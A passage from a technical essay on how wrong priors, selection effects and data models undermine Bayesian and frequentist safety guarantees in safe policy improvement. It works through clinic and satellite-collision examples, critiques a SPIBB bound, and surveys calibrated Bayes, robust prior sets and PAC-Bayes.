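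Smith and Winkler recommend computing a posterior mean for each option and choosing the highest. Posterior means are unbiased given the estimates the executive has, so they remain unbiased for whichever option is chosen. The original estimates are unbiased only given the true values, which the executive doesn't know. In Senn's simulation, the highest of ten measurements would average about 3.4, and the true effect of that drug would average about 0.7, or about a fifth of the measurement, as Bayes' rule predicts.

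The remedy can also change which option is chosen. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label is accurate and reads 50. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins, but their labels are very unreliable and range from 36 to 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50. In a policy search, the unreliable labels correspond to value estimates based on little data.

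*Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a lecture on decision-making under uncertainty, accepts that posterior means remove the curse but questions where the probability distributions come from. If the prior is wrong, selecting the best-looking policy can bring the curse back. Suppose again that all ten policies are just below 0.70 and the clinic uses independent uniform priors. For a policy fixed in advance, the posterior mean averages 0.68 over repeated datasets, so the prior does little harm. The winner of ten has 17 successes on average, and its posterior mean averages 0.82, which is about 0.12 too high. Dawid made the same point in a comment on Senn's 2013 article, writing that sensitivity to the prior can be "enormously inflated" when we select by optimising.

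A prior may also overrate some policies and underrate others, and these errors don't cancel out in a search. Suppose the clinic wrongly believes that five of its ten policies resemble an earlier success and gives them the Beta(17, 5) prior, while the other five keep the uniform prior. The favoured policies need only 17 successes to pass. If all ten have true success rates just below 0.70, each favoured policy is about three times as likely to pass as each of the other five. Policies that the prior underrates are seldom chosen, so the errors that reach deployment are mostly overestimates.

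More data on the leading candidates helps, but the search may also include policies that the data barely cover, whose posteriors stay close to the prior. A problem with 25 states and 4 actions has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies, so a search has many chances to find one that looks good only because the prior is wrong.

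## How a wrong prior undermines the posterior guarantee

Suppose the clinic in the running example has heard of similar policies that succeed nine times in ten, so it starts from a Beta(18, 2) prior. This prior has a mean of 0.90 and carries as much weight as 20 observed trials. It gives a 1.0% probability that the new policy's success rate is below the baseline's 0.70.

The clinic then runs its 20 trials and sees 15 successes. The posterior is Beta(33, 7) and the posterior risk is 2.9%, so the clinic approves the policy. (With 14 successes, the risk would be 6.6% and the clinic would reject it.) But a policy no better than the baseline, with a true success rate just below 0.70, would produce 15 or more successes in about 42% of datasets. It would reach the exact test's cutoff of 18 in 3.5%. If 1,000 clinics tested such policies with this prior, about 416 would approve them, and each would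 report a posterior risk of 2.9% or less.

The calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly, so the error is in the prior, which gives too little weight to success rates like the true one. If success rates did follow the Beta(18, 2) distribution, 15 would be a sensible cutoff, because only about 1% of policies would be worse than the baseline and a policy with a success rate of 0.90 would pass 99% of the time.

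### How far the error rate can rise

The average-calibration result says that if environments really come from the prior, wrongful approvals occur in at most a fraction δ of repetitions. A short argument extends it to a wrong prior. Let p(M) be the prior density of environment M and q(M) the density with which environments really occur. Let w(M) be the frequency, over repeated datasets from M, with which the rule approves a policy that is worse than the baseline in M. Suppose that q(M) is never more than c times p(M). Then

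> ∫ q(M) w(M) dM ≤ c ∫ p(M) w(M) dM ≤ cδ

The first step replaces q with an upper bound, and the second applies the average-calibration result. The rule therefore approves a bad policy at most cδ of the time. The condition on c matters only for environments where the rule could approve a bad policy, because w(M) is zero elsewhere.

Suppose the true success rates are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.70, with a density of 10, so every new policy is worse than the baseline. The uniform prior has a density of 1, so c is 10 and the bound at δ = 5% is 50%, though the actual rate of wrongful approvals is only about 1.5%. The Beta(18, 2) prior has a density of 0.023 at 0.60, so c is about 430 and the bound is above 100%, which makes it uninformative. The actual rate with this prior is about 25%.

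For one fixed environment, no finite c exists if the prior is continuous. Suppose the true rates are spread evenly over an interval of width 0.01. Under the uniform prior, c is then 100. At a width of 0.001 it is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the interval shrinks to a point. If the prior instead covers a finite list of environments and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000, c is 1,000. To keep wrongful approvals below 5%, a user would then have to set δ at 0.005%.

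We can also measure the error in a prior by its total-variation distance ε from the right one, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. Replacing one distribution with the other changes the average of w(M) by at most ε, so wrongful approvals occur at most δ + ε of the time. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws an environment from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. Over H decisions, a wrong prior changes the expected reward by at most about H²ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

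They apply this to meta-learning, where an algorithm learns its prior from many earlier tasks and ε can become small. The result does not protect a hospital with a single environment, because the distance between a continuous prior and a distribution with all its weight on one environment is 1, the largest possible value.

### Priors meant to be uninformative

An analyst who distrusts optimistic priors may choose one that seems to favour no outcome. Suppose a treatment has 100 possible outcomes, one of them catastrophic, and the clinic uses a uniform Dirichlet prior over their probabilities. The baseline is known to cause a catastrophe in 5% of cases, and the new policy is worse if it causes one more often. The new policy's true rate is 20%.

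Ten patients try the new policy, and none has a catastrophe. This happens 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. The prior for a single outcome is Beta(1, 99), and after ten clean samples it becomes Beta(1, 109). The posterior probability that the catastrophe rate is above 5% is

> 0.95¹⁰⁹ = 0.4%

The exact 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%, which is above the true value.

The 0.4% comes almost entirely from the prior. Before any patient was treated, the probability was already 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.6%, so a rule with δ = 5% would have approved the policy with no data. It would even approve the policy after one catastrophe in ten patients, when the posterior risk is 2.5%. If the true rate is 0.2, ten patients have at most one catastrophe 38% of the time, so the rule would approve the policy that often. An exact test at the same level would need 59 patients without a catastrophe.

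The result also depends on how finely the clinic divides the outcomes. If it records only whether a catastrophe occurred, the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and after the same ten patients the posterior risk is 0.95¹¹ = 57%. Both priors are uniform, but they lead to opposite decisions. The 100-outcome prior is also strongly informative about totals, since it gives about a 95% probability that any chosen group of 50 outcomes has a combined probability between 0.40 and 0.60. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) cites Martin and Liu's proof that no truly non-informative prior exists.

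The single-decision tests by Petrik and Russell could not reveal this failure because they drew the true environments from the prior. The low violation rates show only how the methods perform when the prior is right. Lobo and colleagues scored policies on held-out draws from the posterior, which has the same limitation.

Petrik and Russell saw no violations in their RiverSwim test, which is some evidence of safety under an imperfect prior, but this evidence comes from one environment. They also gave every state the same number of samples, whereas logged data usually cover some states and actions much better than others.

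### When data overwhelm the prior

With enough data, the choice of prior often stops mattering. Under the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate, such as the maximum likelihood estimate, with the same spread as that estimate has over repeated datasets. Credible and confidence bounds then nearly coincide, so a 95% credible bound has close to 95% coverage.

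The table applies the 5% posterior rule with the Beta(18, 2) prior to longer trials.

| Trials | Observed success rate needed for approval | False approval rate just below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 42% |
| 200 | 73.5% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 71.5% | 7.5% |
| 20,000 | 70.5% | 5.7% |

When exactly 70% of n trials succeed, the prior raises the posterior mean above the observed rate by 4/(n + 20). The observed rate varies between datasets by about 0.46/√n. At 20 trials, both are about 0.10, so the prior can turn an ordinary result into an approval. At 2,000 trials, the prior's effect is 0.002 and the ordinary variation is 0.010. The excess error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so at 2,000 trials the error rate is still 50% higher than it should be.

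The theorem also requires the prior to give some weight to values near the true one. If the clinic's prior excluded every success rate below 0.75, the posterior risk would be zero even after 20,000 trials with a success rate of 0.60.

Logged data often fail to meet these conditions, even when the dataset is large. The relevant n is the number of times the action in question was tried, so a hospital with a million records may have only 20 for the treatment it wants to use more often. A model with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 unknown transition probabilities, and a uniform Dirichlet prior has the same weight as 100 imagined transitions at each of the 400 state-action pairs. In the catastrophe example, if a fifth of patients have a catastrophe, the posterior mean for that probability is 10.5% after 100 patients and 18.3% after 1,000. Collecting 1,000 observations for every pair would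 take 400,000 transitions even if the baseline tried all the actions equally often.

Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, warn against relying on results like Bernstein–von Mises in small samples, and they give an example where even 100 measurements per average are too few. The example estimates the ratio of two averages whose true values are 0.1 and 0.01, so the true ratio is 10. The measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and the priors are flat. In more than 80% of simulated datasets, the posterior probability that the ratio lies between 6 and 14 was 5% or less. The standard error of each average is 0.1, ten times the true denominator, so the data constrain the ratio very little.

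### No overlap: the prior never fades

A deterministic baseline, like the Vietnam scoring system, provides no data on the actions it doesn't take in a given situation. Estimates for those actions therefore depend on the prior's assumption about similarity, and more data from the same baseline cannot correct that assumption.

Jia and colleagues tested this in simulations. Each person has two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true treatment effect has size 2|x₁||x₂| and is a gain for people with both characteristics positive and a loss for everyone else. The baseline treats only people with x₁ above 0.5. Treated and untreated people therefore never have the same x₁, so every estimate of a treatment effect requires extrapolation. Each dataset contains 200 people, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 obscures effects that are never larger than 2.

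The model is a Gaussian process, a prior over curves. Its length scale sets how quickly effects can change from one kind of person to another. Jia and colleagues tried length scales of 0.5, 1 and 2, which in their kernel give prior correlations of 0.14, 0.48 and 0.78 between the effects on two people one unit apart. Choosing a length scale of 2 therefore means assuming that people on opposite sides of zero often respond alike, although in this simulation the effect can change sign there.

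As the prior became smoother, the learned policies extrapolated further and their true risk, the share of people in groups left worse off, rose. The average outcome generally fell, but it rose slightly under a strict limit on the posterior risk. Jia and colleagues saw the same increase in risk among the worst tenth of 2,000 simulations and with yes-or-no outcomes.

A stronger prior, meaning one that allows less variation in the effects, also raised the true risk. Jia and colleagues attribute the increase to more aggressive extrapolation. The prior was centred on no effect, but a prior that is cautious about the size of an effect can still be too confident about places where nobody has measured it.

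Their limit on posterior risk reduced the true risk for any given prior. But the same limit allowed different amounts of harm under different priors, and nothing in the data could show which prior was right. For the Vietnam application, they repeated the analysis with priors that assumed more or less smoothness and obtained broadly similar scoring rules. This makes the conclusions more credible for that range of priors, but not for effects that change more abruptly than any of those priors allow.

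### The false confidence theorem

Statisticians have also found problems with posterior probabilities in satellite operations, where safety decisions are frequent. Operators estimate the probability that two objects will collide, and they move a satellite if that probability is too high. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines how poor tracking data can, strangely, lower this estimate.

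Suppose the uncertainty in the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined radius. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the standard calculation gives a collision probability of only 1 − exp(−1/200) = 0.5%, so the operator is at least 99.5% confident of safety whatever the data show. NASA's conjunction team tries to compensate by treating any probability above 0.044% as high risk. According to Balch and colleagues, this threshold detects about 91% of impending collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, 65% at twenty times, and none beyond about 34 times.

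They trace the problem to a general theorem. For any true value θ, any level of belief below 100% and any frequency below 100%, there is a false statement about θ that receives at least that much posterior probability in at least that share of datasets.

1. A typical posterior is a density with a finite peak. Choose a height η that the peak stays below in at least the required share of datasets.
2. Draw a region around θ with size α/η. In those datasets, its posterior probability is at most α.
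3. The statement "θ lies outside this region" is false, but its posterior probability is at least 1 − α.

The region can be small. In the 20-trial example with a uniform prior, the posterior density never exceeds 21, so any interval of width 0.05/21 has a posterior probability of at most 5%. If the true success rate is 0.70, one such interval runs from 0.6988 to 0.7012. For every possible dataset, the posterior gives at least 95% probability to the false statement that the success rate lies outside that interval.

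People usually dismiss the theorem because nobody would base a decision on that statement. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) concedes that such statements, in a sense, obviously exist, and asks which useful statements have the problem. For normally distributed estimates and flat priors, statements with a straight boundary, such as "the policy's success rate is at least 0.70", are safe. Statements that a quantity lies outside a convex region, such as a circle, are vulnerable if the true value is on the boundary. In one of Martin's examples, the true value is a point in the plane at distance 1 from the origin, and each coordinate is measured with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior probability that the distance is greater than 1 is always at least exp(−1/2) ≈ 61%, even though the statement is false.

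Suppose a dosing rule is worse than the baseline only if the rate at which patients clear a drug lies within 1 unit of a critical value. A clinic has one unbiased measurement of that rate, with a normal error, and uses a flat prior. It approves the rule if the posterior probability of harm is at most 5%. That probability can be as high as 68% if the error has a standard deviation of 1, but it cannot exceed 8% if the standard deviation is 10, or 5% if it is 16. With a standard deviation of 16, the clinic therefore approves the rule whatever it measures, even when the rule is harmful. If it instead approved the rule only when a 95% confidence interval for the rate lay entirely outside the harmful range, it would approve a harmful rule at most 5% of the time.

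It is an open question how often this happens in sequential problems. Performance depends nonlinearly on the transition probabilities, so the boundary between better and worse environments is usually curved. This curvature means the problem can occur, but not that it is severe.

### Is the prior to blame?

Balch and colleagues blame the additivity of probability. When data are poor, it seems right to assign little belief to a collision, but additivity then requires assigning all the remaining belief to safety. They conclude that frequentists are right not to assign probabilities to fixed facts.

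*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) puts more emphasis on vague priors combined with a nonlinear target. A flat prior over positions in a plane is not flat over distances, because rings of equal width have more area farther out. It makes a distance between 20 and 21 about eight times as likely as one between 2 and 3. In the paper's example, two satellites collide if the distance between them is below 2, and the true distance is 1.99. The estimated distance is 5, with a standard error of 2.5 in each coordinate. The posterior probability of a collision is slightly less than 5%, while a calibrated frequentist calculation gives 22% confidence in one.

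The drug example supports their emphasis. If the clinic had good reason to give the harmful region a 30% prior probability, a useless measurement would leave the posterior risk at about 30%, and the clinic would reject the rule. The risk falls towards zero only because the flat prior spreads its weight over an unlimited range. The theorem still applies to ordinary continuous priors, but the false statements it guarantees may then be as harmless as the one about the tiny interval around 0.70.

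Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, show how the hidden flat prior affects long-run figures. They compared two estimates of how much risk operators would remove by moving a satellite whenever its collision probability exceeded 1 in 10,000. For the satellite Terra, adding up the posterior probabilities implied a reduction of 91%, but the expected share of direct hits that the rule would detect was 71%. The two estimates were closer for the Fermi space telescope (46% and 39%) and the weather satellite NOAA 20 (67% and 70%).

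Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, defend the posterior probability as a basis for action. They compare the problem to two cars parked somewhere in a large car park. Without other information, the cars are unlikely to be side by side, even though better information might show that they are. They accept that a low probability due to poor data does not assure safety. But moving a satellite has its own risks and interrupts its work, so they think operators should require positive evidence of danger before doing it.

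Safe policy improvement reverses that default, because the baseline is already in use and the new policy needs evidence to replace it. If a low posterior risk reflects only poor data, the reasoning of Hejduk and colleagues supports keeping the baseline.

### What Bayesians can do about it

A Bayesian can respond that these examples call for better priors. As a precaution, they can check whether the data are surprising under the prior. With the Beta(18, 2) prior, the probability of 15 or fewer successes in 20 trials is 10%, and the probability of 13 or fewer is 2.6%. A check that rejects the prior when this probability falls below 5% would reject it only at 13 or fewer successes. The clinic approves only at 15 or more, so the check would never stop a wrongful approval in this example. It is more useful with larger datasets, where an observed rate of 0.70 clearly conflicts with an expected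 rate of 0.90.

Another precaution is to report the posterior risk under several priors. After 15 successes, the risk is 2.9% with the Beta(18, 2) prior and 36% with the uniform prior, so readers would see that the approval depends on the clinic's optimism. After 19 successes, the risks are 0.01% and 0.56%, so the choice between these two priors no longer affects the decision.

A third option is a sceptical prior, such as Beta(14, 6), which is centred on the baseline's 0.70 and makes a large improvement unlikely. The table shows the drawback of each choice.

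| Prior | Successes needed in 20 | Approval rate just below 0.70 | Approval rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(18, 2) | 15 | 42% | 99% |
| Uniform | 18 | 3.5% | 68% |
| Beta(14, 6) | 19 | 0.8% | 39% |

Under the sceptical prior, wrongful approvals are rare, but the rule also rejects most policies with a success rate of 0.90. A Bayesian with good evidence for the Beta(18, 2) prior would consider that a serious drawback. The table also shows that the low error rates come from the cutoffs, which anyone could have chosen without a prior. Formal methods can adjust a prior or a cutoff until the rule has the required coverage, but the guarantee then depends on that adjustment.

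Past cases can provide a more objective prior, as in meta-learning, but safety often depends on rare cases. Morris and colleagues discuss an attempt to estimate the prior for satellite distances from past encounters. Most encounters are at large distances, so the fitted curve is largely an extrapolation for the dangerous ones. When they tried the method themselves, the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their implementation. A hospital with records of many ordinary treatment policies would have the same trouble estimating how often a new one is disastrous.

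The frequentist alternative can require many more interventions. Morris and colleagues describe a test that presumes a collision unless the data contradict it and misses at most 1 in 10,000 collisions. A preliminary NASA analysis suggested that using this test would increase the number of satellite manoeuvres about eightfold.

### When the model of the data is wrong

A wrong prior can invalidate only the posterior guarantee, but a wrong likelihood can invalidate the frequentist guarantee as well. The likelihood is the model of how a given environment produces the records, and both the exact binomial test and the Beta posterior use one.

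Suppose the clinic records a third of all failures as successes, perhaps because patients who do badly stop coming to appointments. A policy with a true success rate of 0.70 then has a recorded rate of 0.80 and reaches the cutoff of 18 recorded successes in 21% of datasets. The exact test and the uniform-prior rule both use that cutoff, so their false approval rate is about six times as high as the clinic believes.

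More data make this problem worse. With 2,000 trials, both methods would give almost 100% confidence that the success rate is above 0.70, because the recorded rate would be very close to 0.80. By contrast, the error from the Beta(18, 2) prior had nearly disappeared at 20,000 trials.

The satellite methods have the same weakness. Balch and colleagues recommend moving a satellite whenever the confidence region for its position overlaps the one for the other object, which limits the collision rate without a prior. But they assume that the tracking errors are unbiased and approximately normal, and they note that these assumptions can fail if an operator predicts too far ahead or has too few observations. Morris and colleagues trust their detection rates only if the models of measurement error are right.

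A Dirichlet posterior over transition probabilities and a Hoeffding confidence set around them both require the logged states to contain everything that affects the next state, but importance sampling does not.

In flexible models, the prior is harder to distinguish from the data model. Jia and colleagues point out that their Gaussian process resembles frequentist methods that extrapolate by assuming a maximum rate of change in treatment effects. The Bayesian version puts a smoothness assumption in the prior, which makes abrupt changes improbable, while the frequentist version puts it in the model, which rules them out. If effects change faster than the assumed maximum, the frequentist guarantee can fail too, however many patients the hospital treats under the old policy.

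## Attempts to satisfy both readings

Several methods use a posterior, but their guarantees are about the failure rate over repeated datasets. In some, the meaning of "confidence" changes inside a proof or definition, without comment. Others include a deliberate correction to the posterior, or use a prior in a way that cannot invalidate the guarantee.

### The Beta-based bound for SPIBB

Wienhöft and colleagues prove two theorems that improve the guarantees for SPIBB, the method that copies the baseline wherever data are scarce. Both theorems replace each transition with a chain of transitions that have two possible outcomes each, and guarantee a safe improvement "with high probability 1 − δ". Theorem 3 uses a concentration inequality, so its δ is a failure rate over datasets. Theorem 4 uses the Beta distribution to get a smaller tolerance ζ.

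The lemma behind Theorem 4 begins like a coverage result, with a fixed probability p and a random number of successes k in n observations. But its proof puts a uniform prior on p, treats k as given and integrates over the posterior, Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). This posterior is widest when k is half of n, so the proof uses that width for every k. If each question may fail with probability δ′, the width is

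> 1 − 2 × ( δ′/2 quantile of Beta(n/2 + 1, n/2 + 1) )

The proof uses this width as an upper limit on the distance between the observed and true distributions. With two outcomes, that distance is twice the difference between the observed share of successes and p, so the difference can be at most half the width.

For n = 10 and δ′ = 10%, the quantile is 0.271 and the half-width is 0.229. This half-width is correct as a statement of belief, because the posterior probability that p lies within 0.229 of the observed share is at least 90% for every count from 0 to 10.

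Coverage is lower. If p is 0.5, all 1,024 sequences of ten outcomes are equally likely. The observed share is close enough to p in the 912 sequences with 3 to 7 successes, so coverage is 89.1%. If p is 0.47, seven successes give a share 0.23 away from p, just outside the limit. Only 3 to 6 successes now count, and coverage drops to 79.4%.

Wienhöft and colleagues extend the lemma to any Beta prior and suggest setting the prior's parameters to zero if nothing is known about p. This widens the interval slightly but does not correct its coverage. The table compares the half-widths and the lowest coverage for any p, given 10 observations and a 10% tolerance.

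| Method | Half-width | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.229 | 79% |
| Prior parameters set to zero | 0.249 | 80% |
| Smallest half-width with at least 90% coverage | 0.300 | 93% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.387 | 98% |

The final guarantee may still hold, because another part of the proof is stricter than necessary. It divides δ by S²A², for S states and A actions, although the proof needs accurate estimates for at most SA state-action pairs. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 10%, each interval is allowed to miss the true value 0.001% of the time, when 0.1% would be enough.

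With 20 observations, such an interval misses up to 0.053% of the time, about 50 times the intended rate. Over 100 pairs, this adds up to at most 5.3%, still within the 10% allowed. With 10 observations, the miss rate can reach 0.47% and the total 47%, which exceeds the 10% limit.

At sample sizes this small, the theorem guarantees nothing anyway. On the 25-state grid from the SPIBB experiments, with a threshold of 20, the theorem lowers the tolerance from about 126 to about 62, but the largest possible shortfall is only 0.4. A useful tolerance requires millions of observations per state-action pair, and with that much data the credible and confidence intervals nearly coincide. The flaw is therefore mainly in the theorem's stated guarantee and is unlikely to make a policy less safe in practice.

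Engelen and colleagues reuse the bound. They call it the "currently best-known bound" on the tolerance and do not mention the uniform prior where they introduce it. Their contribution is to pool data from state-action pairs known to share probabilities. In a grid world with a slippery floor, for example, the slip probability may be the same in many places, so the algorithm can count all those slips together. Pooling gives each estimate more observations, which also brings the credible interval closer to correct coverage.

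### Choosing a prior for its coverage

Changing the Beta distribution slightly makes the bound exact. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a success probability, also uses Beta quantiles. After s successes in n trials, its lower limit is a quantile of Beta(s, n − s + 1), whereas a uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1).

In the clinic's 20-trial example, the exact lower bound after 18 successes is 0.717, the 5% quantile of Beta(18, 3). A Bayesian with a Beta(0, 1) prior would get the same bound. Under this prior, the posterior risk is 3.5% after 18 successes and 10.7% after 17. These figures exactly equal the probabilities of getting at least that many successes if θ were 0.70. The rule's false approval rate stays within 5%, and anyone who accepts the prior can also read the 3.5% as a posterior probability.

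This prior is hard to justify because its density is proportional to 1/θ, so its total weight is infinite and almost all of it is on success rates near zero. It also works only for lower bounds. An exact upper bound needs a Beta(1, 0) prior, which puts almost all of its weight on success rates near one.

Statisticians call a prior probability-matching if its credible bounds have correct coverage, at least approximately. In smooth problems with one unknown and continuous data, the coverage error of the Jeffreys prior's one-sided bounds shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for most priors. For a success probability, the Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). In the clinic's example, it gives a posterior risk of about 6% after 17 successes and 2% after 18, so the cutoff is again 18.

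*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) compares the two-sided Jeffreys interval with several others. The interval in most textbooks, which uses a normal approximation, performs badly even in large samples. When the true probability is 0.005, the nominal 95% textbook interval has 94.5% coverage with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. The Jeffreys interval's coverage, averaged over all true probabilities, is very close to the nominal level even in small samples. Its coverage at individual probabilities still varies above and below that level, which is unavoidable with counts unless the method adds artificial randomness.

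"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" recommends the Jeffreys interval or the similar Wilson interval for up to 40 trials. It calls the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user needs coverage to reach the nominal level at every true probability. Safe policy improvement requires this, because a hospital faces one environment and gets no benefit from extra coverage in others. The coverage of the unmodified Jeffreys interval also falls furthest below the nominal level when the true probability is near 0 or 1, and rare catastrophes have probabilities near 0.

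Full coverage can take fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality requires. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, survey better intervals for the transition probabilities of Markov decision processes. In one of their examples, a possibly loaded die is thrown five times and one face never comes up. At 90% confidence, the upper limit on that face's probability is 0.55 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.45 with the Clopper–Pearson interval. Better intervals, combined with methods that exploit the structure of the decision process, cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100. Meggendorfer and colleagues suggest using the same improvements in reinforcement learning, and *More for Less*, which Wienhöft also co-wrote, would be a natural place to start. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) already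 uses Clopper–Pearson intervals in all its experiments.

Matching is much harder for whole policies. With many unknowns, the matching prior depends on the quantity of interest, so a prior that matches for one policy's return may not match for another's. A policy search would need a prior that matches for every policy it might select. Choosing the prior to achieve coverage also gives up the main attraction of the Bayesian approach, since the prior can no longer reflect what the clinic knows about similar treatments.

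### Stopping when the posterior is confident enough

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) also defines confidence as a frequency but computes it as a posterior probability. Its method, PSyCo, trains a policy in a simulator and then checks whether the policy meets a safety constraint often enough. The paper defines a required confidence of 98% as a limit of 2% on the rates of false positive and false negative verdicts over repeated checks. But the algorithm runs the policy repeatedly, updates a Beta posterior from a uniform prior, and stops as soon as the posterior probability of either verdict reaches 98%.

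Suppose the policy must satisfy the constraint in at least 85% of runs, and 24 successes in a row are enough for a positive verdict. A policy whose success rate is just below 85% has a 2% chance of succeeding in its first 24 runs. That alone uses up the permitted error, and the policy could still pass after any later run.

The total error is much larger. Without a limit on the number of runs, a policy at exactly 85% eventually gets a positive or negative verdict, so the chances of the two add up to 100%. A positive verdict is wrong for a policy just below 85%, and a negative one is wrong for a policy at or just above it. At least one of the two error rates must therefore be close to 50% or higher. Belzner and Wirsing's experiments stop after 1,000 runs, so some checks end without a verdict, but the false positive rate is still above 2%.

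The Bayesian guarantee still holds because a posterior doesn't depend on why the algorithm stopped. If true success rates followed the uniform prior, at most 2% of the positive verdicts would be wrong.

Frequentist intervals have the same problem if an algorithm keeps collecting data until they look good. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in most earlier work on estimating the value of a decision process from samples. Some versions of the procedure are certain to eventually stop at an interval that excludes the true value.

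A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability 1 − δ, so an algorithm can stop at any time. Each interval is wider than one designed for a single look at a fixed sample size. Even so, a tool built on confidence sequences needed on average one fiftieth of the samples that the previous best method used, partly because it avoids dividing δ between separate checks. Confidence sequences help when an algorithm can request more data, but a single valid interval is enough for a fixed set of logs.

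### Calibrated Bayes

In 1984, the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that applied statisticians draw their conclusions from a posterior and check them with frequency calculations. This approach later became known as calibrated Bayes. A clinic could apply it to a safety rule.

1. Choose a range of environments, including some in which the new policy is slightly worse than the baseline.
2. Simulate many datasets from each one and apply the posterior rule to them.
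3. Count how often the rule approves a worse policy.
4. If this happens too often in any environment, lower the posterior risk at which the rule approves, and repeat.

The clinic with the optimistic Beta(18, 2) prior approved at 15 successes, which gave a false approval rate of 42%. The posterior risk under this prior is 0.33% after 17 successes and 0.08% after 18. To get the false approval rate below 5%, the clinic would have to lower its limit on posterior risk from 5% to, say, 0.1%. It would then need 18 successes, the same as in the exact test, so it would gain nothing from its prior.

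If the clinic checks only the environments it considers plausible, it can keep some of the prior's benefit, but the error rate applies only to those environments. The simulations can also take a lot of computation. Estimating a 5% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 datasets per environment, and each dataset requires a complete policy search if the policy depends on the data.

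Recent work has measured the coverage of posterior intervals for policy values. In *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood*, Ouyang, Gong and Bondell (2026) study one-step decisions in which the best action depends on the case. They avoid assuming a distribution for the importance-weighted rewards because these follow no standard one. For each possible policy value, they consider the distributions of weights and rewards whose mean weighted reward equals that value, and find the one that makes the observed data most likely. They use the likelihood of the data under that distribution as the likelihood of the policy value, and combine it with a flat prior.

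One simulation compared posterior intervals with standard intervals based on a chi-squared approximation. It used a problem with ten actions, a baseline policy worth 0.75 and a new policy worth 0.83, and was repeated 10,000 times. In large samples, the coverage of both kinds of interval approached the stated 90% and 95%. In small samples, both were too cautious for the baseline, though the posterior intervals were less so. For the new policy, the standard intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have, and the posterior intervals were more reliable.

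These results are encouraging, but they apply only to one simulated problem and to policies fixed before the evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues also analyse data that mimic a weight-loss trial in adolescents, where they report a 92% posterior probability that a new policy raises the success rate by more than 0.10. They had fitted the policy to those data and describe no separate data for testing it, so the simulated coverage does not apply to this probability. The method is also slow when it compares many policies, because every likelihood value requires solving an optimization problem and their grids have 10,000 points for one policy and a million for two.

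*Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) estimates the effects of policies that raise or lower each person's chance of treatment, and shows that a flexible model's coverage can worsen with more data. In one simulation, bands from Bayesian regression trees contained the whole curve of true effects in 87% of datasets of 500 people but only 75% of datasets of 5,000, because the bands narrowed faster than the model's bias shrank. A correction based on the efficient influence function, which removes the leading part of that bias, raised coverage to 97% with 500 people and 95% with 5,000. It widened the bands by 13% and 5%, respectively.

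### Allowing for other priors

Someone who doubts a prior can use a set of priors instead and approve a policy only if the posterior risk is at most δ under all of them. If environments are drawn from any prior in the set, this rule wrongly approves a policy in at most a fraction δ of repetitions. A set of all possible priors would be useless, because it includes one with all its weight on a success rate of 0.69. Under that prior the posterior risk is 100% whatever happens in the trials, so the rule never approves anything.

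A more practical set of priors keeps most of the weight on the original prior and lets a small share ε follow any distribution. Suppose the optimistic clinic admits a 10% chance that its Beta(18, 2) prior is wrong in some unknown way. The worst place for that 10% is just below 0.70, where a bad policy is most likely to produce a high count. The highest posterior risk in the set is 5.9% with 17 successes and 1.6% with 18, so the cutoff rises from 15 to 18 and the false approval rate falls from 42% to 3.5%.

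This kind of set also limits the false approval rate in every environment. As before, let w(M) be the frequency of wrongful approvals in environment M. The set includes a prior that gives M a weight of at least ε. Under that prior, M comes up in at least a fraction ε of repetitions, and wrongful approvals make up at most a fraction δ of all repetitions, so

> ε w(M) ≤ δ, and therefore w(M) ≤ δ/ε

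With δ = 5% and ε = 10%, the limit is 50%. To guarantee a limit of 5% this way, the clinic would have to set δ at 0.5%, which raises its cutoff to 19, the same cutoff as under the sceptical prior. The argument also covers policies chosen from the same data, because it applies to the whole procedure.

The main obstacle is computation. For each candidate policy, the clinic has to find the environment that best fits the data among those where the policy is worse than the baseline. This is easy with one unknown success rate but can be very hard with thousands of transition probabilities. Choosing ε also requires judgement, because the data do not determine it.

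### PAC-Bayes: a prior over policies

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, use a prior P over policies rather than environments. The user chooses P before seeing the data, giving more weight to the policies they expect to select.

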